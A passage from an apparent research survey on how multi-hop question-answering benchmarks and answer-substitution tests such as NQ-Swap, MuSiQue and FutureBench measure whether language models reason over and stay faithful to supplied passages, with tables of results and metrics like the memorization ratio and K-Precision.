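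Chen and Durrett also tested a model that saw only the question and the answer options. On WikiHop, which is multiple-choice, it was right 59.7% of the time, about as often as some published systems that read the documents. They then made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine random entities from the documents to each answer. The model was right 68.0% of the time without the documents, compared with 70.0% for the best model that trained on the same format and read them. One likely reason it did so well is that few options are of the right kind. If the question asks for someone's employer and only one option is an organization, a model can choose it without reading the documents. Because this shortcut bypasses the passage completely, multiple-choice versions are a poor basis for testing faithfulness.

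Ho and colleagues released 2WikiMultiHopQA a year after these studies and tested a single-paragraph model on it. The model scored 55.9, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA, which they took as evidence that more of their questions needed several steps. The comparison probably makes the new dataset look better than it is, because they had used a single-hop model to divide their data. That model solved 154,878 questions, 80% of the total. They put all of these in the training set and drew the development and test sets from the rest.

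### Adding misleading paragraphs

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, looked for evidence that ordinary models actually take the shortcuts available to them. In a sample of 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA, they found 26 that a reader could answer by matching words in the question with one sentence. One asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics organization. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and the father is Peter Schmeichel, but the reader doesn't need to know that because the context mentions only one such vote.

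They blocked this route by adding fake paragraphs, which they made in four steps:

1. They copied the gold paragraph that contains the answer and changed the answer to something similar, such as "World's Best Defender".
2. They replaced the title of the copy, and any mention of the other gold paragraph's title, with titles from elsewhere in the dataset. The copy was then about someone or something else, so the original answer was still the only right one.
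3. They added another paragraph that mentioned the new title. Otherwise, a model could have learned to spot a fake by its title, which would have appeared nowhere else.
4. They removed an original distractor for each paragraph they added, to keep the total at ten.

Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered examples and found none in which the fake answer was valid. With four fake paragraphs for each paragraph that contained the answer, a standard model's exact match fell from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96.3% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the new answer came at least partly from a fake paragraph. Training the model on altered examples brought its score back up to 37.7. A model they designed to work in two steps fell from 47.7 to 34.7 and recovered to 40.7 with the same training.

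"World's Best Defender" is an unfaithful answer, because in the text that title belongs to someone other than Schmeichel's father. The answer can't have come from the model's training data, since the researchers had only just invented it, so the model took it from the wrong paragraph of the context.

Min and colleagues looked for misleading paragraphs in Wikipedia. From the 50 that best matched each question, they chose the eight from which their single-paragraph model was most likely to draw an answer. The model's score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after training on such distractors. Because this model cannot combine paragraphs, its recovery shows that most of the questions still didn't need two steps. The harder distractors disrupted the patterns the model had learned, but didn't make the dataset a much better test of reasoning.

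### Asking about each step

If a model has followed a chain, it should also be able to answer a separate question about each link. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...?*, split 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA into two parts each, using a program and then checking the results by hand. They put the whole questions and the parts to three leading models. The figures are percentages of the 1,000 questions, by exact match:

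| Result | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question right | 58.1 | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| Whole question and both parts right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Whole question and second part right, first part wrong | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Both parts right, whole question wrong | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Models got at least one sub-question wrong for 50–60% of the multi-hop questions they answered correctly. Exact-match scoring inflates this figure because it rejects answers such as "1986 to 2013" when the expected answer is "from 1986 to 2013". With the looser matching that Tang and colleagues also tried, the range is 38–49%.

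In one of their examples, the question asks what year Guns N' Roses made a promo for a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A model correctly answered 1999. When the researchers asked which film this was, it answered *True Lies*, one of the distractors, instead of *End of Days*. It had presumably found the year by looking for the band's name. The third row of the table counts such failures, the most common type for all three models. The fourth row shows the compositionality gap, which was rare in these models.

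However, a model that fails one part of a question when asked it separately may not have skipped that part when answering the whole question. The second part should be easier than the whole question, because it has the same answer and names the bridge entity. Yet DFGN answered 49.3% of the second parts correctly, a lower share than for the whole questions. The models had trained on long, convoluted questions, so unfamiliar wording may explain some of their failures.

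### Disconnected reasoning

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how much of any model's score came from shortcuts, without building a special model or writing new questions. They defined disconnected reasoning (DiRe) as reaching the answer by combining what the model gets from separate parts of the evidence, without any part influencing how it reads the others.

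Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One gold fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent in 1947. Suppose that a model reads the context twice, with a different gold fact missing each time:

| Missing fact | What the model can find |
|---|---|
| India's independence | The Cold War started in 1947, but no country became independent. |
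| The start of the Cold War | India became independent, and no other country did. |

The second reading gives "India" with high confidence, and the first gives nothing useful. The more confident answer is correct, even though the model never compared the two dates. If the context also mentioned Nigeria's independence in 1960, the second reading would leave two candidates, and the model would need the date of the Cold War to choose between them.

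The DiRe probe applies this procedure to every question in a dataset. Let $s_i$ be the model's F1 on question $i$ with the full context, and $d_i$ the F1 of the more confident answer from the two partial readings. The share of the score that disconnected reasoning can explain is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(s_i, d_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. The minimum ensures that a partial reading earns no more credit than the model got with the full context. If a question has $n$ gold facts, there are $2^{n-1}-1$ ways to divide them into two groups, which makes one for two facts and seven for four. The probe tries them all and uses the one with the highest score.

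XLNet, a large language model for its time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. According to the probe, only 17.5 of those points required it to connect the two paragraphs. A much simpler model scored 60.2 overall, with about as many points from connecting paragraphs, so most of XLNet's gain came from disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues also ran the probe on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. This version scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should if the probe works.

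The researchers acknowledge that the probe can misjudge a model that relies on memorized facts. A model that has memorized when the Cold War started can connect that date to India's independence even when the context omits it, and the probe will wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning. This mattered little for models in 2020, but today's models have memorized far more. A high DiRe score for a current model could mean either that it skips steps or that it fills them in from memory.

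Trivedi et al. (2020) also proposed a way to make existing datasets harder to answer through shortcuts. Each question appears with three contexts of equal length. One lacks the first gold paragraph, one lacks the second, and one lacks only a distractor. The model has to judge whether each context is sufficient, and it gets no credit for its answer unless all three judgments are right. In the Cold War question, a model that ignores the fact about the Cold War can't tell when that fact has been removed. An XLNet model trained to exploit disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original HotpotQA but only 40.7 on this version. The task also comes closer to testing faithfulness, because a model must recognize that the context is insufficient in order to abstain.

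### MuSiQue

Largely the same team then built a dataset from scratch. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) use a simple model to explain why shortcuts are a bigger problem in longer chains. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability $r$. On a question with $k$ steps, it answers correctly with probability $p^k$ if it follows the chain and $r$ if it takes the shortcut. With $p = 0.9$, following the chain succeeds 81% of the time for two steps and 66% for four. A shortcut with $r = 0.7$ therefore does worse than the chain for two steps but better for four, so a sound dataset needs $r$ to be less than $p^k$.

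To keep $r$ low, they composed multi-hop questions out of single-hop ones and tested each link before using it:

1. They collected questions and passages from SQuAD, Natural Questions and three other datasets. They discarded questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since many of these were annotation errors.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that the other question mentions. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it fits with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
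3. They gave a trained model the first question without its passage, and discarded the question if the model could answer it.
4. They removed the bridge entity from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the model the gold passage and nine distractors. They discarded the question if the model could still answer it.
5. They joined the surviving pairs into questions of two, three or four steps. Some are simple chains, and in others two branches meet at a later step.
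6. They split the data so that no single-hop question, answer or gold passage in the training set also occurs in the development or test sets.
7. They gave each question a context of 20 paragraphs. They searched for distractors using the single-hop questions with the bridge entities removed, and took them only from passages that had come with the single-hop questions they collected.
8. Crowdworkers checked the links and wrote the final wording, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

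The fourth step is the main defense against the shortcuts found in HotpotQA, and only 26.5% of the second questions passed it. The seventh step makes the distractors hard to recognize because each could be evidence for some other question.

The result is 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two steps, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. A three-step example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?":

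Billy Giles → **Belfast** → **Northern Ireland** → pound sterling

Trivedi and colleagues compared the dataset with the two earlier ones, using training sets of equal size. The figures are F1, and all rows except the first show what models can achieve without doing the task properly:

| Reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
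| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model that sees only the context | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model trained on the DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The single-paragraph model scored about half as much on MuSiQue as on the other two datasets. Even a model that had not seen the question scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It could also pick out the gold paragraphs almost perfectly, so they must have differed systematically from the distractors. Nearly a third of the answers in that dataset are "yes" or "no", which helps a model that guesses.

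The researchers then removed their safeguards one at a time. Without the filters in the third and fourth steps, the single-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With distractors from all of Wikipedia, it rose to 41.7. Splitting the questions randomly into training and test sets had the largest effect, raising the score to 85.1. With that split, a model that saw the context but not the question scored 69.5, apparently because it had learned which answers went with which passages, much as T5-11B did with the repeated test questions in Natural Questions.

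The best model tested on MuSiQue scored 49.8, compared with 78.0 for people. It worked step by step and did worse on longer chains, scoring 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step ones and 28.1 on four-step ones. Another model, which read the whole context at once, scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. The effect of extra steps can therefore depend on how a model approaches the questions. The second model also scored 72.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about 30 points more than on MuSiQue. Both datasets are multi-hop, so the number of steps can't explain much of that difference.

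MuSiQue is less well protected against models that answer from memory. The third step removes questions that a model can answer without a passage, but the researchers applied it only to the questions that begin a chain. The model they used also contained much less factual knowledge than later models such as GPT-4o. In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered some of the finished questions without documents.

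A second version of the dataset, MuSiQue-Full, pairs every question with an additional context that lacks some of the evidence. The researchers picked one step of each question at random and kept its answer out of all 20 paragraphs. A model has to recognize which context is sufficient and answer from that one, and it scores zero on the pair if it misjudges either context. The single-paragraph model scored 35.7 on the ordinary test set and 2.3 on the pairs, while the best model fell from 52.3 to 34.8. One of the researchers judged 50 of the contexts by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so about a tenth of the labels may be wrong.

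A model that remembers the missing fact may treat the incomplete context as sufficient and get no credit for the pair. This penalty is unfair in a test of reasoning, for the same reason as in the DiRe probe, but right in a test of faithfulness, because the context doesn't support the answer.

### Shortcuts and faithfulness

A shortcut is primarily a flaw in a test of reasoning, and a model that takes one can still be faithful to the passage. A model that answers "pygmy chimpanzee" because the context describes only one animal has skipped a reasoning step, but its answer is faithful because it came from the context and the two gold paragraphs together support it.

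The shortcut becomes a problem when researchers alter the context. If they change "pygmy chimpanzee" to "river chimpanzee" in the bonobo paragraph, a model that follows the chain and a model that takes the shortcut will both answer "river chimpanzee". The edit shows that both models used the bonobo paragraph rather than memory, but not whether either read the paragraph about the reserve.

Suppose instead that the researchers delete the paragraph about the reserve. Nothing in the context now connects the reserve to an animal, so a faithful model abstains. A model that takes the shortcut still answers "pygmy chimpanzee". This answer is unfaithful, but the model may have picked the only animal mentioned in the context rather than remembered which animal the reserve protects. The graduate students in the study by Min and colleagues also had to answer with a gold paragraph missing. They still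 scored 82.1, though they probably didn't know most of the answers from memory.

Asking the question again without the text helps to show whether a model remembered the answer or just picked the only animal mentioned. A model that remembered the answer can usually still give it, while one that used the shortcut no longer has an animal to pick. Yes-or-no and comparison questions are an exception, because a model can guess the answers without the text or any memory of the facts.

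## Replacing the answer in the passage, from 2021

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues published an automatic method for making a passage contradict a model's memory. A program replaces the answer in the passage, and the researchers check whether the model's answer changes with it. They used the MRQA version of Natural Questions, and later researchers call the altered questions NQ-Swap.

### From Germany to Taiwan

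One query is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and its passage includes the words "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". The method has four steps:

1. A program that recognizes names keeps the questions whose answer is a person, organization, place, date or number. Germany is a place, so this question stays in.
2. The program picks a replacement under one of four policies. Here it picks Taiwan, another place.
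3. It replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage and makes the replacement the new reference answer. In the altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan.
4. The researchers score a model only on questions that it answered correctly with the original passage. If it couldn't find Germany there, its failure to find Taiwan would mean little.

The faithful answer is now Taiwan. The model in the example still answered Germany.

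The fourth step doesn't show that the model has memorized the original fact, since it may have taken "Germany" from the original passage. If so, the altered passage doesn't contradict anything the model has memorized. Several later studies therefore first test the model on each question without a passage.

The policies differ in how plausible the replacement is. For the query "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", the original answer is Saint Peter. Longpre and colleagues repeated their human check of the original passages on the altered ones, and also judged whether the answer was grammatical in its place:

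| Policy | Replacement | Example | Grammatical | Reader finds expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | Something of the same type, chosen by its Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
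| Type swap | An answer of a different type | The United Nations | 16% | Not tested |

Corpus substitution is the standard test, and its edits alone would cost even a careful reader about nine points.

### The memorization ratio

After a substitution, a response can match the original answer, the substitute or neither. Let $p_o$, $p_s$ and $p_n$ be the shares of responses in each group, so that $p_o + p_s + p_n = 1$. To compare memory with the passage, Longpre and colleagues set aside the responses that match neither and calculate what share of the rest match the original:

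$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s} = \frac{p_o}{1 - p_n}.$$

This is the memorization ratio. Two invented models, each tested on 100 questions, show what it leaves out:

| | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20/100 = 20% |
| Model B | 5 | 20 | 75 | 5/25 = 20% |

Model A gives the passage's answer four times as often as Model B, yet their ratios are the same. A low ratio shows that a model seldom repeats the original answer, but a model that answers nonsense could also have a low ratio. The ratio should therefore be reported with the share of substitute answers.

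For corpus substitutions, Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the responses that matched neither the original answer nor the substitute. Nearly half were not in the passage, such as "the oiled bird" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". Another 17.5% were unrelated words from the passage. A fifth should have counted as the original or the substitute but failed exact match, such as "Amsterdam" for the substitute "New Amsterdam" or "the astros" for the original "the Houston Astros".

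Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that the ratio reduces a model's behavior to a single number, although some facts are harder to override than others. A model that reads "Harry hugged Voldemort" may still answer that the two are enemies, but it has no prior knowledge that conflicts with "Susie hugged Alia." Du and colleagues propose scoring each entity by how much a model's answers about it shift across many contexts. In the model they studied most closely, answers shifted less for entities that were common in the training data.

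### What the first tests found

Longpre and colleagues got the first results from T5 models they had trained on Natural Questions or on a set of news questions. These results are for 2021 systems, which learned many of the answers during that training. The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time. The model trained on news questions repeated the original answer up to 75% of the time.

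Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers the models had seen in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. The ratio was also much higher for test questions whose answers occurred in the training data than for the others, at 27.1% and 1.5% in one comparison.

Adding altered passages to the training data cut the first of these figures to 1.9%. It also raised exact match on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0, so answering from memory had been reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

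Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, traced much of this habit to the way the models were trained. Longpre and colleagues had given T5 one retrieved passage per training question, and that passage often lacked the answer, which rewarded the model for recalling it. Chen and colleagues trained Fusion-in-Decoder, which can read many passages together, and replaced the answer in all the passages at test time. In this table, each model read the same number of passages in training and testing, and the last four columns are percentages:

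| Passages | Retrieved passages contain answer | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 72.9% | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 88.7% | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

The model trained on 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when it read a single passage at test time, so the training mattered more than the amount of text it read. The table also shows that the ratio can be low even when the model often fails to give the substitute. With 20 passages, the ratio was 2.0%, but the model gave the substitute only half the time.

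### How believable the false passage is

Replacing one name can make a passage contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a program replaced "Washington, D.C." with "London", producing a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. This answer is unfaithful to the passage, but the rest of the sentence suggests it, so the model's memory may not be the only cause.

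Xie and colleagues compared such swaps with coherent passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch to support the false answer. They first asked each of eight models, without a passage, for its answer and the background behind it. They kept only cases in which the model repeated its answer when given that background and a separate program classified the false passage as supporting the false answer. The models often kept their own answers when given the swaps but mostly adopted the false answers in the coherent passages. On PopQA, a set of single-hop questions, the memorization ratio with two coherent false passages was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

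The ratio was higher on StrategyQA than on PopQA for seven of the eight models. For one small model, Vicuna-7B, it was 44.9% on StrategyQA and 1.7% on PopQA. StrategyQA's true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, and its false passages argue for the opposite conclusion instead of naming a different person or place. The higher ratios could therefore mean that models are less faithful on multi-step questions or that they fail to follow the argument in the passage, and the comparison doesn't show which.

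GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4% when it was given one passage that supported its memorized answer and one that contradicted it. The ratio no longer measures faithfulness in this case, because the context supports both answers.

A coherent passage can still make an unbelievable claim. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how far the false answer was from the true one. For 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made progressively larger changes to names, so that "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", then "Bilgorn Grevalle", then "Blob Lawnface".

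One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without it. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the researchers changed the document's figure to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when they changed it to 300 mg. Across the dataset, models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had been confident of their own answer. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

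A score on altered passages therefore depends on how the passages were edited as well as on the model. Researchers can compare two models on the same passages, but a difference in scores between two datasets may arise because one has more believable falsehoods.

### NQ-Swap on newer models

Newer models still do worse on NQ-Swap than on the original passages. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their average F1 was 56.9 on NQ-Swap and 76.0 on the same questions with the original passages. If editing flaws lower these models' scores about as much as they lowered the human readers' scores, they would explain nearly half of the 19-point drop.

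On the unaltered datasets, the same models averaged 84.5 on the single-hop SQuAD and 63.5 on the multi-hop HotpotQA. That gap is slightly larger than the one caused by substitution. A multi-hop score 20 points below a single-hop score therefore does not by itself show that a model is answering from memory instead of the passage.

NQ-Swap is also harder than other tests of the same kind. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, with instructions to answer strictly from the context. The models gave the passage's false answer on 50–63% of NQ-Swap questions, compared with 82–85% of questions with machine-written false evidence and 96–100% of questions adapted from CounterFact, a collection of altered facts. The models and the instruction were the same throughout, so much of the shortfall comes from the NQ-Swap items themselves,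 perhaps from their awkward edits.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) supports the same conclusion by comparing the probability a model assigns to each answer instead of collecting its responses. Qwen3-8B assigned the passage's answer a higher probability for 88% of NQ-Swap items and 98% of items from the dataset that Xie and colleagues built with coherent passages.

### Faithfulness-QA and FutureBench

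Substitution takes so little work that it can produce very large datasets. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026), released in April 2026 mainly to train models to follow their context, used a program to apply corpus-style substitution to SQuAD and TriviaQA. The program drew replacements from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. It succeeded for 56.7% of the 174,640 original questions, which left 99,094 items.

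In 64% of the failures, the program failed because it could not match the answer to a named entity. Many of these answers were descriptive phrases or common nouns. Any dataset made this way tests faithfulness on names, dates and numbers, and can't show whether a model would follow a passage about, for example, why something happened.

The program checked 200 items from the SQuAD half, and all of them passed. But it checked only that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable, not whether the result made sense. In one TriviaQA passage, the program replaced Chicago, so the actor David Soul is now born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In another of the published examples, the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the excerpt from the altered passage still describes the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives, so a faithful model would answer "Maldives"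 and be marked wrong.

Models may also learn the questions in a fixed dataset, or the facts behind them, over time. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) addresses this with 3,629 questions about dated news events, and researchers can keep adding more. Each question has three passages of similar length, written by Gemini 3 Flash: one supports the true answer, one supports a planted false answer and one lacks the answer. Lai and Huang also ask each model the question without a passage, to test whether it can answer from memory.

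When a new model appears, researchers can rerun the old questions to compare it with earlier models on identical text, and add questions about events too recent to be in its training data. An event that was too recent for one model may be in the next model's training data, so the same false passage can test both a model that can't have learned about the event and one that may have.

When told to give the answer it believed correct, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about events from before its training data ended and 92.0% of those about later events. It could rarely answer questions about the later events without a passage, so it usually had no remembered answer that conflicted with the false one. The high adoption rate for later events is therefore weak evidence that a model would follow a passage that contradicts its memory.

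Gemini 3 Flash also judged the responses. No person checked its labels, but a second model agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200. A model judge may be less reliable when the reference answer is false. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language models, including GPT-4o, judged less accurately after researchers swapped the reference answer. Such a judge might mark "Taiwan" wrong because the United States actually fought Germany.

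### Should a model follow a false passage?

Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model abandons a correct answer for a false one in a document. They argue that models should not blindly repeat what they read, and cite reports that a Google search feature recommended glue on pizza, presumably because it had retrieved a joke or a mistake. By this standard, a test such as NQ-Swap penalizes a model for rejecting a falsehood. Longpre and colleagues had partly acknowledged this problem in 2021, noting that a model might have good reason to doubt a text in which they had replaced a name or number with something of the wrong type.

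The argument for following the passage is that the user may have information the model lacks. Lee and colleagues, in their study of six open models, mention passages that report recent events or contain information only the user has. Jin and colleagues add questions about a particular document or policy. If a company's new policy allows 20 days of leave but the model was trained on an old version that allowed 25, an employee needs the answer "20". The text alone doesn't show whether the new number is an update or a mistake. Researchers can't easily collect thousands of real updates that a model has not yet learned, so they use invented ones.

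The two sides disagree about when faithfulness is desirable, which depends largely on what the user asked for. The answer "Germany" is unfaithful to the altered passage whatever the instruction. That is a mistake if the user asked what the passage states, but "Germany" is the better answer if the user asked who really fought in the war.

Jin and colleagues built this into their scoring. They gave models the same NQ-Swap questions and passages under two instructions, and changed which answer counted as correct. One instruction was to answer strictly from the context. The other was to treat the context as possibly misleading and put the true answer first. The figures are percentages:

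| Model | True answer, no passage | Passage's answer, when told to follow it | True answer, when told to put truth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.5 | 63.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.5 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 59.5 | 17.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 60.0 | 63.0 | 35.5 |

Qwen2.5-14B could give the true answer to 91.5% of the questions, but gave it for only 42.0% when given the false passage, despite the warning. Models can therefore fail by ignoring a passage they should follow or by following one they should ignore, and a score under one instruction would reveal only one of these failures.

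Small changes in an instruction's wording can also affect how often models adopt false answers. Lai and Huang compared a basic instruction to give the answer the model believed correct with an instruction to check whether the passage was trustworthy and use it as the main basis for the answer. On events from before the end of the models' training data, the second instruction raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. For example, o4-mini could correctly identify Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's December 2020 pick for health secretary, but under the second instruction it adopted the false answer Julian Castro from the passage.

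On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang instructed models to give the passage priority, without asking them to check it. All five models tested adopted the passage's false answer more often than under the basic instruction, and adding a request to check the passage lowered the rate again. The rule about which source to prefer seems to have caused the increase, though the instructions also differed in other wording. A study that reports how often a model followed false passages should therefore also report the exact instruction.

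A model could also give the passage's answer and point out that it conflicts with what the model knows. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, testing five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could reliably answer without a document. In the multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Models that did mention it usually kept their own answer. Standard substitution tests score by exact match, so they can't give credit for a response such as "The passage names Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany".

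### Why a chain is harder to edit

Substitution suits single-hop questions because the changed fact is also the answer. Once "Taiwan" replaces "Germany", the new answer follows from one sentence, and the passage needs no other information about Taiwan.

In a multi-hop question, the result depends on which step the researcher edits. The MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died has three steps: from Giles to Belfast, from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and from Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Replacing "pound sterling" with "yen" is as easy as a single-hop edit, but it tests only the last step, as in the bonobo example.

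Suppose the program instead replaces every mention of Belfast with Lagos, as the single-hop method requires. Giles now dies in Lagos, but Lagos is now in Northern Ireland, so the answer is still the pound sterling. If the program changes only the passage about Giles, the question can't be answered from the context, because nothing there places Lagos in a country. A model that answers "naira" has followed the edited passage and supplied the other two steps from memory. To make "naira" the faithful answer, the researcher has to add passages that place Lagos in Nigeria and give Nigeria's currency, and make sure no other passage still has Giles dying in Belfast.

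Comparison questions raise a different problem, because replacing the answer's name in the passage removes someone the question asks about. The answer to "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" is Lincoln, but if another name replaces his, the passage no longer mentions him. The researcher has to edit a date instead, and changing Einstein's birth year from 1879 changes the answer only if the new year is before 1809. Datasets that put false facts inside a chain, such as ConFiQA, therefore need more than a program that swaps names.

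## Scoring free-form answers on both kinds of dataset, from 2023

Substitution tests count a response only if it matches one of two short answers. This suited models that returned a name or a date, but chat models usually answer in sentences. One HotpotQA question asks at which theater the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a residential artist. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, repeated most of the question, named the composer and the Ars Nova Theater, and added that the theater is in New York City. Not counting articles, this response has 20 words, and only three are in the reference, "Ars Nova Theater", so it gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.26, although human annotators judged it correct.

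In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Vaibhav Adlakha and colleagues had people judge 1,200 responses from four models. People judged 961 of them correct, but only 22% of these counted as correct under exact match, and 39% had an F1 score of at least 0.5. Of the 239 responses that people judged incorrect, only one counted as correct under exact match. Among the correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were simply more elaborate than the reference answer.

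The choice of metric also changed which model looked best. On Natural Questions, a Fusion-in-Decoder model trained on the dataset scored 46.6 on exact match, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.4. GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead on recall, one of the two parts of F1, at 58.0 to 54.5. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so it is a fairer measure of correctness for chat models, but it doesn't measure whether the passage supports those words.

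### Four models and three datasets

Adlakha and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness separately. They tested GPT-3.5, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Llama-2 with 7 billion each. They used the open-domain version of Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and TopiOCQA, in which each question is part of a conversation. Each model took three tests:

- It received the gold passage or passages and an instruction to answer the question. The researchers measured how much of the response came from the text.
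- It received a passage on a related subject that was unlikely to contain the answer, taken from just below the thousandth place in the search results. The instruction now added that the model should respond "I don't know" if the answer wasn't in the text.
- It received the gold passages again, with the instruction that allowed it to abstain. This showed whether the instruction made the model abstain too readily, a problem that later paired tests of abstention examine more closely.

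Four graduate students also rated 600 responses from the first test, 50 for each model on each dataset. Two of them rated each response, and a third settled disagreements. They set aside 56 responses because the gold passage wasn't relevant to the question. Of the other 544, they marked 85.3% as fully supported by the passage, 9.0% as partially supported and 5.7% as unsupported. The unsupported responses included Flan-T5's date for the switch from lead to graphite in pencils.

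### K-Precision

To score thousands of responses without human readers, the researchers proposed K-Precision, where K stands for the knowledge supplied to the model:

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{words in the response that also occur in the passage}}{\text{words in the response}}.$$

Suppose the passage is "Mary Shelley was born in London in 1797" and the response is "Mary Shelley was born in London, England". Six of the seven words are in the passage, so K-Precision is 6/7, or 86%. "England" lowers the score because the passage doesn't mention it, even though the detail is true. The response "London" would score 100%.

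K-Precision leaves out recall because a good answer is usually much shorter than the passage. An older metric, the F1 score between the response and the whole passage, correlated slightly negatively with the human ratings.

The researchers compared 13 metrics with those ratings, counting only fully supported responses as faithful. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 100 (a perfect one), the correlation was 49.8 for K-Precision, 55.0 for GPT-4 as a judge and 23.9 for GPT-3.5 in the same role. K-Precision, which counts words, thus did nearly as well as GPT-4, the best model available, and was much cheaper. But neither correlation is high, and both depend on the metrics' scores for only about 80 responses that were not fully supported.

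### Higher scores on the multi-hop dataset

The full results, in percent, were:

| | Flan-T5 | Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Precision, Natural Questions | 94.0 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 69.4 |
| K-Precision, HotpotQA | 92.1 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| Declined with gold passage, Natural Questions | 24.8 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 57.8 |
| Declined with gold passages, HotpotQA | 1.6 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 61.5 |
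| Declined with irrelevant passage, Natural Questions | 92.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Declined with irrelevant passage, HotpotQA | 77.1 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 97.7 |

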